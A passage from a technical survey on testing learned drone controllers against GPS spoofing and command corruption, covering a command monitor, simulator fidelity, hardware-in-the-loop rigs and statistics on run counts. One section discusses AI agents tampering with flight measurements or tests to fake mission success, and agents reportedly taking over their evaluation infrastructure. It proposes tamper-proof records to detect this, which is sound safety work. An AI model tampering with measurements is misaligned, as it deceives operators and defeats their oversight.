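Dash and colleagues assumed that no attacker could change ARMOR's commands on their way to the motors. That is reasonable for an outsider with a radio transmitter or a laser, who can only affect what the drone senses, but less so for an intruder in the onboard software, who may be able to change readings, settings and commands. The AI model that runs the mission could also introduce false data, if it can alter the measurements that guide it or that people use to judge it.

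The state estimator responds the same way to a false GPS message whether a spoofer fooled the receiver, a malicious program forged the message or an AI agent edited it, but the defences differ. Requiring programs to prove their identity may stop the malicious program, but not an agent that the operator has authorised to write to the same place.

### The right command, then a different one

In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) studied an intruder who changes the policy's output and leaves the readings alone. Their policy issues four commands. Pitch moves the drone forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed. The software holds the commands in memory until the actuators read them, and Salehi and Pattabiraman assume the intruder can overwrite them before then. The false data therefore enters after the policy, whereas all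 four of the usual injection points come before it.

Hardening the policy's inputs cannot prevent corrupted software from changing a correct command before it reaches the motors. ARMOR's encoder is designed to recover the drone's true state from false readings, but here the readings are true, so there is nothing to correct. The estimator's plausibility check doesn't help either, because the sensors correctly show the drone leaving its course.

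Ordinary feedback gives some protection, even when the policy does not detect the corruption. Suppose a policy requests 2 degrees of tilt for every metre the drone is off course, and the intruder adds a constant 4 degrees. The drone moves sideways until the policy requests 4 degrees in the opposite direction, and could then settle 2 m off course. This works only while the drone stays stable and the policy can request enough tilt to cancel the addition.

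### A monitor in front of the motors

ASGARD adds a small neural network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. At every step it calculates

corrected command = M(latent state, received command, expected next state)

where M is the monitor. The latent state is a summary of 15 numbers, which an encoder calculates from the drone's motion and its own executed commands over the last 80 time steps. The expected next state is a prediction of where the drone should be, and how it should be moving, if the motors carry out the policy's original command.

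Training follows ARMOR's teacher–student method, except that the privileged information describes the changed command instead of a false reading. The teacher monitor trains on both corrupted and untouched examples, so it learns to output the original command when it has been changed and to leave correct commands alone.

Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with ARMOR and with a plain learned policy that had neither an encoder nor a monitor. They trained ARMOR on corrupted commands too, so its results don't merely reflect unfamiliarity with the attack. The share of missions each controller completed was:

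| Corrupted command | Plain policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

With one corrupted command, ASGARD completed 95% of missions on average and never crashed. ARMOR averaged 50%, ranging from 23% for roll to 85% for gain. With all four commands corrupted, ASGARD crashed in 10% of missions and the other two controllers crashed in all of them. This combined attack, shown in the last row, differed from the others in more than the number of commands corrupted, because it also used smaller changes to most of the commands and ended sooner.

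The distances are harder to interpret. Under thrust attacks, ARMOR never crashed but failed 32% of its missions. A mission counted as a success if the drone came within 5 m of its waypoint. If the failed flights had been even 2 m from the waypoint during the attack, the overall average would be at least 0.64 m, but the reported average is 0.57 m. Either those flights went wrong after the attack ended, or the figures are not in metres, which may also be true of those in the ARMOR paper.

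### Does the monitor repair commands or replace them?

The policy calculates its command from the latent state alone, and the monitor receives the same latent state. The monitor could therefore learn to reproduce the policy's command and ignore the one that arrives. If so, running the policy a second time just before the command reaches the motors would give the same protection without a new network.

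The results point partly in this direction. When the error in the roll command grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in every one. A monitor that recalculated the command would be unaffected by how slowly the error grew. But after training only on corrupted gain commands, ASGARD completed just 44% of missions with corrupted pitch, so it had not learned to ignore the received command completely. Pitch commands had always been correct in that training, and the monitor had no reason to distrust them. (It still did much better than ARMOR, which completed 16%.)

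A comparison with a second copy of the policy would settle the question, but Salehi and Pattabiraman did not run that comparison. Their plain policy lacked both the encoder and the monitor, so it cannot show what the monitor contributed by itself. They also did not test a policy trained with an adversary that interferes with its commands, the method used to produce the starting point for the Cranfield policy. They argue, correctly, that such a policy cannot intervene once a command has been changed, but it might still tolerate the change better than ARMOR did.

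The protection depends on what the intruder can access. The study assumes that the encoder, policy and monitor sit in read-only memory, while the commands must be in writable memory because the software recalculates them at every step. The latent state, the expected next state and the monitor's output also change at every step, so an intruder who can overwrite the commands may be able to overwrite these values too, unless the hardware protects them. The monitor shortens the interval in which a changed command does harm but does not eliminate it.

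ASGARD also has no separate detection step. Its designers consider this an advantage because the drone keeps flying, but the drone can also correct its commands without alerting the operator and complete the mission with its software still compromised. Recording both the received and the corrected command would help, because a persistent difference between them is a warning sign.

### What only a real board could test

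All of these results come from simulations of one quadrotor model in gym-pybullet-drones, as in the ARMOR study. The team leaves the transfer to real drones for later work.

The simulator passes numbers directly between programs and does not reproduce an autopilot's memory. It can show how a changed command affects the flight, but not whether the monitor would run late enough to catch the change. That depends on how the flight software stores and forwards commands, so testing this requires the real firmware and preferably the real board. If the policy ran on a separate computer and sent commands to the autopilot by cable, the monitor would have to run on the autopilot's side to catch changes made along the way.

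Memory should be less of a problem than it is for ARMOR. Eighty steps of 12 state values and four commands, at four bytes each, take about 5 KB, roughly a tenth of the working memory available to Hegre and colleagues' network. Speed is harder to predict, because the encoder, policy and monitor must all finish within each control cycle.

In real flight, wind could lead the monitor to change a correct command. The network that predicts the next state learned from simulated flights without attacks, so a gust that the simulator never produced could make the drone miss its predicted state, much as a changed command would. False GPS data could have a similar effect, because the monitor relies on an estimate of the drone's motion. Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude sensor attacks from their study, but a HITL rig could test their effect by giving the board a false position, leaving its commands alone,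 and recording what the monitor changes.

They also exclude attacks on the ground station and the mission plan. If an attacker changes the destination in either one, the policy will issue correct commands for flying there, and the monitor will pass them on.

### When the model can write to its own measurements

An AI agent that manages missions from a ground station could have the same access as that intruder, but with the operator's permission. The danger is that it makes a failed mission look successful.

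Researchers call this measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving one. For example, a model trained to write code that passes automated tests might alter the tests. Measurement tampering is a special case of specification gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

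A small flight policy cannot corrupt the software from inside. Hegre and colleagues' network, for example, outputs only motor commands, which cannot change a GPS message, a log file or a score. Such a policy can influence its readings only by flying differently. If its training penalised only the obstacles visible to its camera, it might learn to point the camera away from obstacles. That would be specification gaming, and a tester could expose it by measuring the true distance to obstacles instead of relying on the camera image.

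Unlike a learned flight controller, a language-model agent plans in text and acts through software tools, which may let it run programs, edit files and send messages. It could need these abilities for legitimate work on a flight computer or ground station, such as changing the compass settings while investigating a compass fault. The same permissions could let it change what the drone senses or what the operator later reads. In July 2026, AI agents took control of part of the infrastructure that was evaluating them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

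Roger and colleagues built four collections of text examples in which the measurements are sometimes wrong, and tested methods of detecting when they are. They did not train a model to tamper with the measurements. In one collection, short programs may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, and three measurements indicate whether it is still there. When all three indicate that it is, the case is a "real positive" if they are right and a "fake positive" if the diamond is gone.

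Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. Detectors are trained without access to the truth about the untrusted examples. In the vault collection's training data, 40% of the untrusted examples were real positives and 10% were fake, so one apparent success in five was false. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing would score 50%. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most collections but left considerable room for improvement.

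A drone's mission log might contain its final position, the remaining distance to the goal and a note that it has arrived. If the software calculates all three from the same position estimate, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the drone arrived, as in the vault example, because a false estimate makes all three wrong.

A false arrival in a log doesn't prove tampering. Amiri's simulated Phoenix recorded one through ordinary navigation error when nobody had altered anything, so a tester has to rule out navigation error before blaming the model.

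### Testing the aircraft or testing the model

An injection rig can reproduce the effects of tampering on a flight. The tester writes the false reading that an agent might have written, and the estimator, policy and aircraft respond to it. The Gazebo studies of false messages already work this way. But because the tester decides in advance that the tampering will happen, the flight provides no evidence about whether an agent would tamper with readings, how often, or under what circumstances.

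None of the flight experiments described so far answers that question. In the White Sands, Purdue and SpecGuard experiments, researchers chose the false data themselves, and no language-model agent had access to the measurements. Roger and colleagues' benchmark addresses the problem, but it uses only text and involves no aircraft.

To study the model, a tester would have to give an agent a mission and realistic access to a simulated ground station, then let it act without intervening. Some missions should be impossible, such as flying to a destination beyond the battery's range, because an agent that can succeed honestly has little reason to fake the result. The tester could then repeat the missions with read-only access. If false arrivals became much rarer, write access would be the likely cause, and the tester could look for the changes the agent had made. If they stayed as common, navigation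 error would be a better explanation.

If an agent never tampered in 100 independent missions, its true tampering rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The agent might also behave differently if it could tell that the drone was simulated, which is hard to rule out by flying more missions on the same rig.

Any such test needs a record of the drone's true position that the tested system cannot alter. The autopilot's log isn't suitable, because it contains the autopilot's own estimate and the agent may be able to edit it. A simulator always computes the true position, but in SITL the simulator, autopilot and ground station often share one computer, where an agent with broad permissions could reach the simulator's files. HITL with an autopilot board makes it easier to separate them, provided that the agent has no account on the computer running the simulation.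 The program that scores the flight needs the same protection, because an agent that can't alter the record might still change the score.

The tracking cameras in the Purdue hall could supply such a record. Because they also feed the simulated GPS receiver, the rig would have to save their measurements before they reach it, on a computer that neither the drone nor the ground station can write to. Outdoors, a sealed GPS logger with no connection to the flight computer would guard against an agent that edits files, but a radio spoofer could fool the logger and the drone's receiver at once. A spoofing test therefore needs a record from something other than GPS, such as radar or cameras on the ground.

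## What fidelity a test of a learned controller needs

A simulator and a spoofer both give an autopilot sensor readings that do not match its real surroundings. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) treats both as generators of stimuli. In its terms, a producer alters what a receiver senses. The receiver condenses its readings into an internal state, such as a position estimate, and acts on that state. The state is plausible if it is consistent with the receiver's model of the world. A plausible state that does not correspond to reality is an illusion.

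In their example, a robot on a flat plane uses the strength of signals from three towers to work out its distance from each one. Each distance defines a circle around a tower, and the robot places itself where the circles meet. If the producer changes the signals so that the circles meet somewhere else, the robot has an illusion. If the circles no longer meet, the robot has no plausible position. In a numerical test, the producer needed 31 steps to lead the robot to the wrong destination, and 64 when the robot also limited how far its position could move in one step.

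A spoofing test on a rig runs an attack inside a simulation. The simulator has to reproduce the situations the vehicle would meet in the real world, so that a board on a bench behaves as if it were flying. The spoofer then tries to make the vehicle misbehave by making the board's position estimate depart from the simulated flight. If the simulated flight is already inconsistent, as it was when a real LiDAR sat on a desk beside a simulated drone, the tester cannot tell whether the attack or the simulation caused a crash.

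These definitions do not say how closely the simulation must match reality. That depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

### What the experiments used

The main experiments differ in how much of the flight they simulated and in what they could check:

| Test | What was real | Injection point | Controller | Runs | Checked in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands, Shepard and colleagues | Drone, receiver, radio signal | Radio signal | Conventional | At least three | Was a flight test |
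| Chamber, Sathaye and colleagues | Commercial drones, radio signal | Radio signal | Conventional | Several drone models | Real drones in a chamber |
| Gazebo, Pekaric and colleagues | Nothing | Sensor message | Conventional | Several scenarios | No |
| Purdue bench, Goppert and colleagues | Autopilot board | Reading inside the autopilot | Conventional | Many attack sizes | Apparently not |
| MIXED-SENSE, Pant and colleagues | Drone, board, inertial sensors | Sensor message | Conventional | One crash, one recovery | Real indoor flight |
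| LiDAR road test, Sato and colleagues | LiDAR, small ground vehicle | Laser light | Conventional | Several speeds | Real driving, no drone |
| Korea University, Jung and colleagues | Nothing | Position given to the policy | Learned | Example flights | No |
| Cranfield, Panda and colleagues | Nothing | Policy observation | Learned | 100 per traffic density | No |
| ARMOR, Dash and colleagues | Nothing | State estimate or observation | Learned | Not reported | No |
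| SpecGuard, Dash and colleagues | Drone, autopilot board | Sensor reading, in software | Learned policy takes over after an alarm | Over 18,000 simulated, 20 flown | Yes |

Only SpecGuard combined a learned policy, real flight hardware and false GPS data in one closed loop.

### A learned policy on a real board

SpecGuard's policy learned to follow rules from the drone's mission plan, such as keeping away from obstacles and staying above a minimum height. Dash and colleagues wrote the rules in a formal language that can require a condition to hold throughout a flight or to become true within a set time. The training reward depended on how well the drone followed each rule. The policy trained with this graded reward broke no rules in attack-free simulated missions, compared with about 25% of cases when the reward recorded only whether each rule was followed.

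The ordinary controller flies the drone until the attack detector raises an alarm. The learned policy then receives the reconstructed position, velocity, acceleration and attitude, and chooses one of six directions in which to adjust the path. The ordinary controller takes over again when the detector signals that the attack has ended. A version of the policy that flew the whole time needed about 20 hours of training instead of five and recovered more slowly.

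The real-world tests used a Tarot drone and an Aion ground rover, with the policy running on each vehicle's Pixhawk board. Each vehicle completed 20 missions of one to three minutes, half with obvious sensor errors and half with subtler ones. The drone broke a rule in 10% of its missions and the rover in 5%, and the rover recovered every time.

In the only drone mission the team describes in detail, the drone climbed to 10 m and flew a rectangle while software falsified its GPS readings. Without SpecGuard, the drone drifted off course and then veered sharply down and to the left. With it, the drone stayed near 10 m and followed all the rules.

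This is the best evidence so far that a learned policy can run on a real autopilot and help a drone survive false GPS data. It is weaker evidence of how a policy responds to such data directly, because the detector and the reconstruction program acted first, and the policy would never have taken over if the detector had missed an attack.

The false readings also came from software in the sensor interface, so no receiver had to process a false signal. Dash and colleagues say all the earlier defence studies they cite simulated attacks in software too, because real signals are difficult to inject. They excluded LiDAR spoofing, which they considered a problem for cars. As of late 2026, no published closed-loop experiment seems to have tested a learned policy flying a drone while a real receiver processes false or jammed GPS signals, or while someone attacks the drone's LiDAR.

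### Why a learned policy depends on its simulator

Engineers give a conventional controller a fixed structure and tune a few gains. Training a learned controller adjusts thousands of parameters or more and reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior that works only in the simulator.

Suppose a simulator gives a policy exact positions 50 times a second. The policy could learn to calculate the drone's speed from the difference between consecutive readings. If each real reading has a random error of 2 cm, the difference has a typical error of about 2.8 cm, which over 0.02 seconds becomes a speed error of 1.4 m/s. A conventional controller would normally take the drone's speed from the state estimator, which smooths out such noise.

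A policy trained on simulated attacks could also learn to recognise the attack software. If that software always removes the usual sensor noise when it inserts a false position, the policy could detect the attack from the missing noise. It would then do well on the rig but might fail against a real spoofer. Testing it with a second injection program not used in training could expose this.

One remedy is to correct the simulator with real flight data. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, Swift, a drone that beat human champions at racing. The team flew an early policy on the real drone, measured how its position estimates and motion differed from the simulation, and added models of those differences to the simulator before training further. The corrections came from flights without an attacker,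 so they would not make the simulator reproduce how a receiver behaves when someone jams it.

Another remedy is to vary the simulator so much that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it. *SkyJEPA* (2026) supports this approach. Its network learned from simulated data to predict a quadrotor's motion, and a planner used those predictions to control a real drone. The network needed no further training, even after the team changed the propellers or added a load. The team attributes this to the breadth of the data.

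*E2E-Fly* (2026) measures the real drone, compensates for delays, randomises the simulator and models sensor noise, and together these methods produced a close match between simulated and real responses. But randomisation helps only with what designers think to vary. A simulator that varies GPS noise in every flight may still never expose the policy to a receiver that loses its satellites and locks onto a false position.

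### Sensor response and timing

Showing that an attacker could mislead a particular drone requires testing the real sensor. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* describes transmitting false signals to a DJI Mavic 2 Pro and its hand-held controller, both indoors and outdoors. In both settings, the hand-held controller showed the false location as its own, but the drone did not accept the signals. The researchers assume that DJI had added a countermeasure. Sathaye and colleagues did mislead DJI drones in a chamber, so the outcome probably depends on the model, the firmware and the method. A simulator in which the receiver accepts every false signal would not reproduce these differences.

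Sensor errors can also make flight differ from simulation without an attack. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that gets a fallen drone off the ground and into a stable hover. Simulation and flight differed most in how far the drone drifted. The team attributed this mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which measures movement from images of the ground and can become very unreliable in some conditions.

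If the claim concerns only what the drone does after accepting a false position, it is enough to send that position as a sensor message, but the message has to arrive at the right time. Eschmann and colleagues, who flew one policy on ten real quadrotors, found that errors in the simulated dynamics did little to hinder the move from simulation to flight, but that delays and other side effects of the firmware had a strong influence, especially on policies with memory. This is likely because such a policy uses recent commands and movements to infer how the drone responds. If the firmware adds a delay that was absent in training, the drone may seem more sluggish than it is, and the policy may overcorrect.

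This is a good reason to use HITL for learned controllers. *Air Learning* (2019) already describes plugging a drone's computer into a simulator to measure how fast learned policies run on it, though without any attack. A spoofing test also has to match the sensor's delay, as Pant and colleagues did for GPS in MIXED-SENSE.

### Agreement between sensors, and what the autopilot does about it

Any claim that a drone can detect an attack or recover from it depends on how the sensors disagree. When a spoofer shifts the GPS position, the inertial sensors still respond to the drone's true motion, so a rig must calculate their readings from the true simulated flight. If it calculated them from the false path, they would agree with the GPS and even an excellent detector would find nothing. The rig must also simulate noise and drift in the inertial sensors, because without them the disagreement would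 be easier to detect than in flight.

To show how false GPS data affects the complete drone, a test has to include the state estimator in the loop. Jung and colleagues ran the estimator and the learned policy in separate simulators, so their test could not show how the two would affect each other. The test also has to measure the mission's outcome, because Panda found that false data could pass the estimator's check and still ruin the mission.

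Fail-safes can hide the policy's own response, because the policy stops controlling the drone when the autopilot switches to a fail-safe mode. According to DroneXL, a drone's automatic reaction to losing GPS is not always the safe one, and returning to the take-off point is often a mistake. A crash may therefore result from the fail-safe, and a safe landing is little evidence of how well the policy performs. The test log should record which controller was flying the drone at each moment, and the tester could repeat the simulated flight with the fail-safe disabled.

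Testing a narrower claim, such as that a network will steer into a visible obstacle when its goal appears to be behind it, requires much less fidelity. The tester can change the goal input directly and leave out the receiver and estimator. The result then applies only to the network, and the tester should not present it as a successful GPS attack on a drone.

### The aircraft and its surroundings

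Claims about collisions and safe distances need an accurate model of the aircraft. Eschmann and colleagues found that errors in the dynamics mattered little, but that finding applies mostly to errors in values engineers can measure, such as a slightly wrong mass, rather than to forces the simulator leaves out.

*A Highly-Efficient Hybrid Simulation System for Flight Controller Design and Evaluation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from ShanghaiTech University in which a small quadrotor flew into a space with a low ceiling. Air flowing between the drone, the floor and the ceiling drew the drone up until it stuck to the ceiling. A standard model predicted that it would fly as if in the open. The team's hybrid simulator, which calculates the surrounding airflow and uses simpler formulas close to the drone, reproduced the real flight. This matters for spoofing tests because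 a false height reading could send a drone towards surfaces where the standard model fails.

The team also used the simulator to tune a conventional controller for a short race. Tuning cut the simulated time from 12.20 to 6.92 seconds and the real time, with the same settings, from 13.04 to 7.14 seconds. The tuned totals agree to within about 3%, but comparing only totals would miss a larger difference on the first leg, which took 0.76 seconds in simulation and 1.00 in flight.

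Agreement was worse in another test, when a drone flew a figure of eight outdoors and estimated its position from inertial sensors alone. The simulated path was noticeably shifted from the real one. Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to wind and errors in the real drone's position estimate, since the simulation had no sensor noise. A larger, slower drone with centimetre-accurate satellite positioning matched its simulation closely. A spoofing test takes away that accurate positioning, so a simulation that closely matches normal flight may not match flight under spoofing.

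The team expects the simulator to suit learned controllers too, but the controllers in these tests were conventional. *ASTER* (2026) provides a comparison for a learned policy, which flew a quadrotor with a hanging load:

| Track | Simulated time | Real time | Simulated top speed | Real top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s |
| Two loops | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s |

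The speeds agree to within about 6%, but the real single loop took 37% longer, though the team calls the differences in time slight. At 4 m/s, a lag of 0.36 seconds puts the drone about 1.4 m behind. If false GPS data began at the same moment in both flights, the drone would be at a different point on the track in each, possibly on the other side of an obstacle.

How realistic the scene must look depends on the controller's sensors. Miao, Shen and Mitra argue in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints* (2025) that standard simulators often lack the visual detail that camera-based policies need. They built photorealistic copies of racing tracks, trained a controller in them and flew it on a real drone without further training. A policy that uses only GPS and inertial data doesn't need photorealistic images, though a city scene still needs buildings that block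 and reflect satellite signals. Simulated LiDAR needs accurate shapes and reflections more than realistic colours.

### What existing standards require

Engineers in aviation and spaceflight have rules for deciding when to trust a simulation. *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, a UK military regulation, requires evidence that a simulation comes from a credible source and suits its intended use. This supports judging fidelity against the specific claim being tested instead of calling a whole rig "high-fidelity".

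NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is the current version of a standard that dates from 2008. *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, counts 43 mandatory requirements in the standard. The guide describes a scale that rates the evidence behind a simulation from 0 (insufficient) to 4. A simulation reaches level 4 for validation only if all of its outputs compare well with data from the real system. NASA (2026) has drafted a handbook to help engineers comply with the standard.

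A single fidelity score would overstate how realistic most spoofing rigs are. MIXED-SENSE, for example, would score high on aerodynamics but low on the receiver's response. Scoring each part of the rig separately would be more accurate. The top fidelity level would still be hard to reach for GPS attacks, because the comparison data would have to come from authorised ranges or shielded chambers.

*Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) recommends that engineers assess a simulation's influence, predictability and credibility. Influence is how much of the safety case rests on the simulation, and predictability is how far the simulation extends beyond tested conditions. A rig tested only in normal flight is well beyond those conditions as soon as someone injects false data.

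European aviation bodies have published guidance for narrower purposes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) covers the structures of large aeroplanes. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) is closer to drones. It describes how simulation can replace some or all flight tests of handling for aircraft that take off and land vertically. But it assumes a human pilot in the simulator, so a developer could not apply it to a learned controller without changes.

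### How many runs are enough

Even a perfect rig needs many runs to show that crashes are rare. If each run has the same independent chance p of a crash, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest crash rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a crash, or 50 hours if each run lasts a minute in real time. If one run crashes, it takes about 4,750 runs, or 79 hours. Ten benches in parallel would cut the 50 hours to five.

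The flight tests are far smaller. SpecGuard's drone flew 20 times without crashing, which is consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14%. It recovered in 18 of those flights, close to the 90–92% recovery rate in simulation, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) shows a similar drop in the number of tests from simulation to real flight, for a learned policy without an attacker. The team flew 100 trajectories in Gazebo with PX4 but repeated only 10% of them on a real drone. In a real flight to 12 goals, the drone reached them all but flew too close to an obstacle on one leg, by up to 8 cm. If the 12 legs were a random sample, the true rate of such legs could be as high as about a third.

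More runs do not correct a wrong model. Three thousand simulated flights with an unrealistic receiver give a precise crash rate for the simulated drone, not the real one. The formula also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If only one in 1,000 combinations of route and false data causes a crash, and does so every time, the average crash rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that combination always succeeds. Crash-free runs with one kind of false data are also weak evidence of safety against another, since robustness transferred poorly between kinds in the Cranfield study.

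Fast software simulation is therefore better for searching. At 50 times real time, 3,000 one-minute flights take an hour, and a search program can use each result to choose the next test. Adding detail can slow the simulation enough to lose this advantage. Wang and colleagues' simulator ran some single-drone flights faster than real time, but it took five times the real flight time to simulate the low-ceiling flight and ten times to simulate a five-drone flight through a forest. Both simulations were too slow for a rig with a real autopilot board.

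HITL is better for confirming what the search finds. A tester should replay the simulated crashes on the board, along with a random sample of the safe flights. Replaying only the crashes would reveal false alarms but miss flights that are safe in simulation and crash on the board. Replaying 300 randomly chosen safe flights would take five hours of bench time. If none crashed, the tester could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the flights that were safe in simulation would crash on the board.

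The bench still simulates the aircraft, so some cases also need real flight tests. Twenty flights are too few to establish a low crash rate, but each one provides thousands of points for comparing the estimator's innovation, the policy's commands and the drone's true position with the simulation. If the innovation diverges from the simulation first, the fault is probably in the sensors or the estimator. If the commands match but the paths diverge, the aircraft model is the more likely cause.
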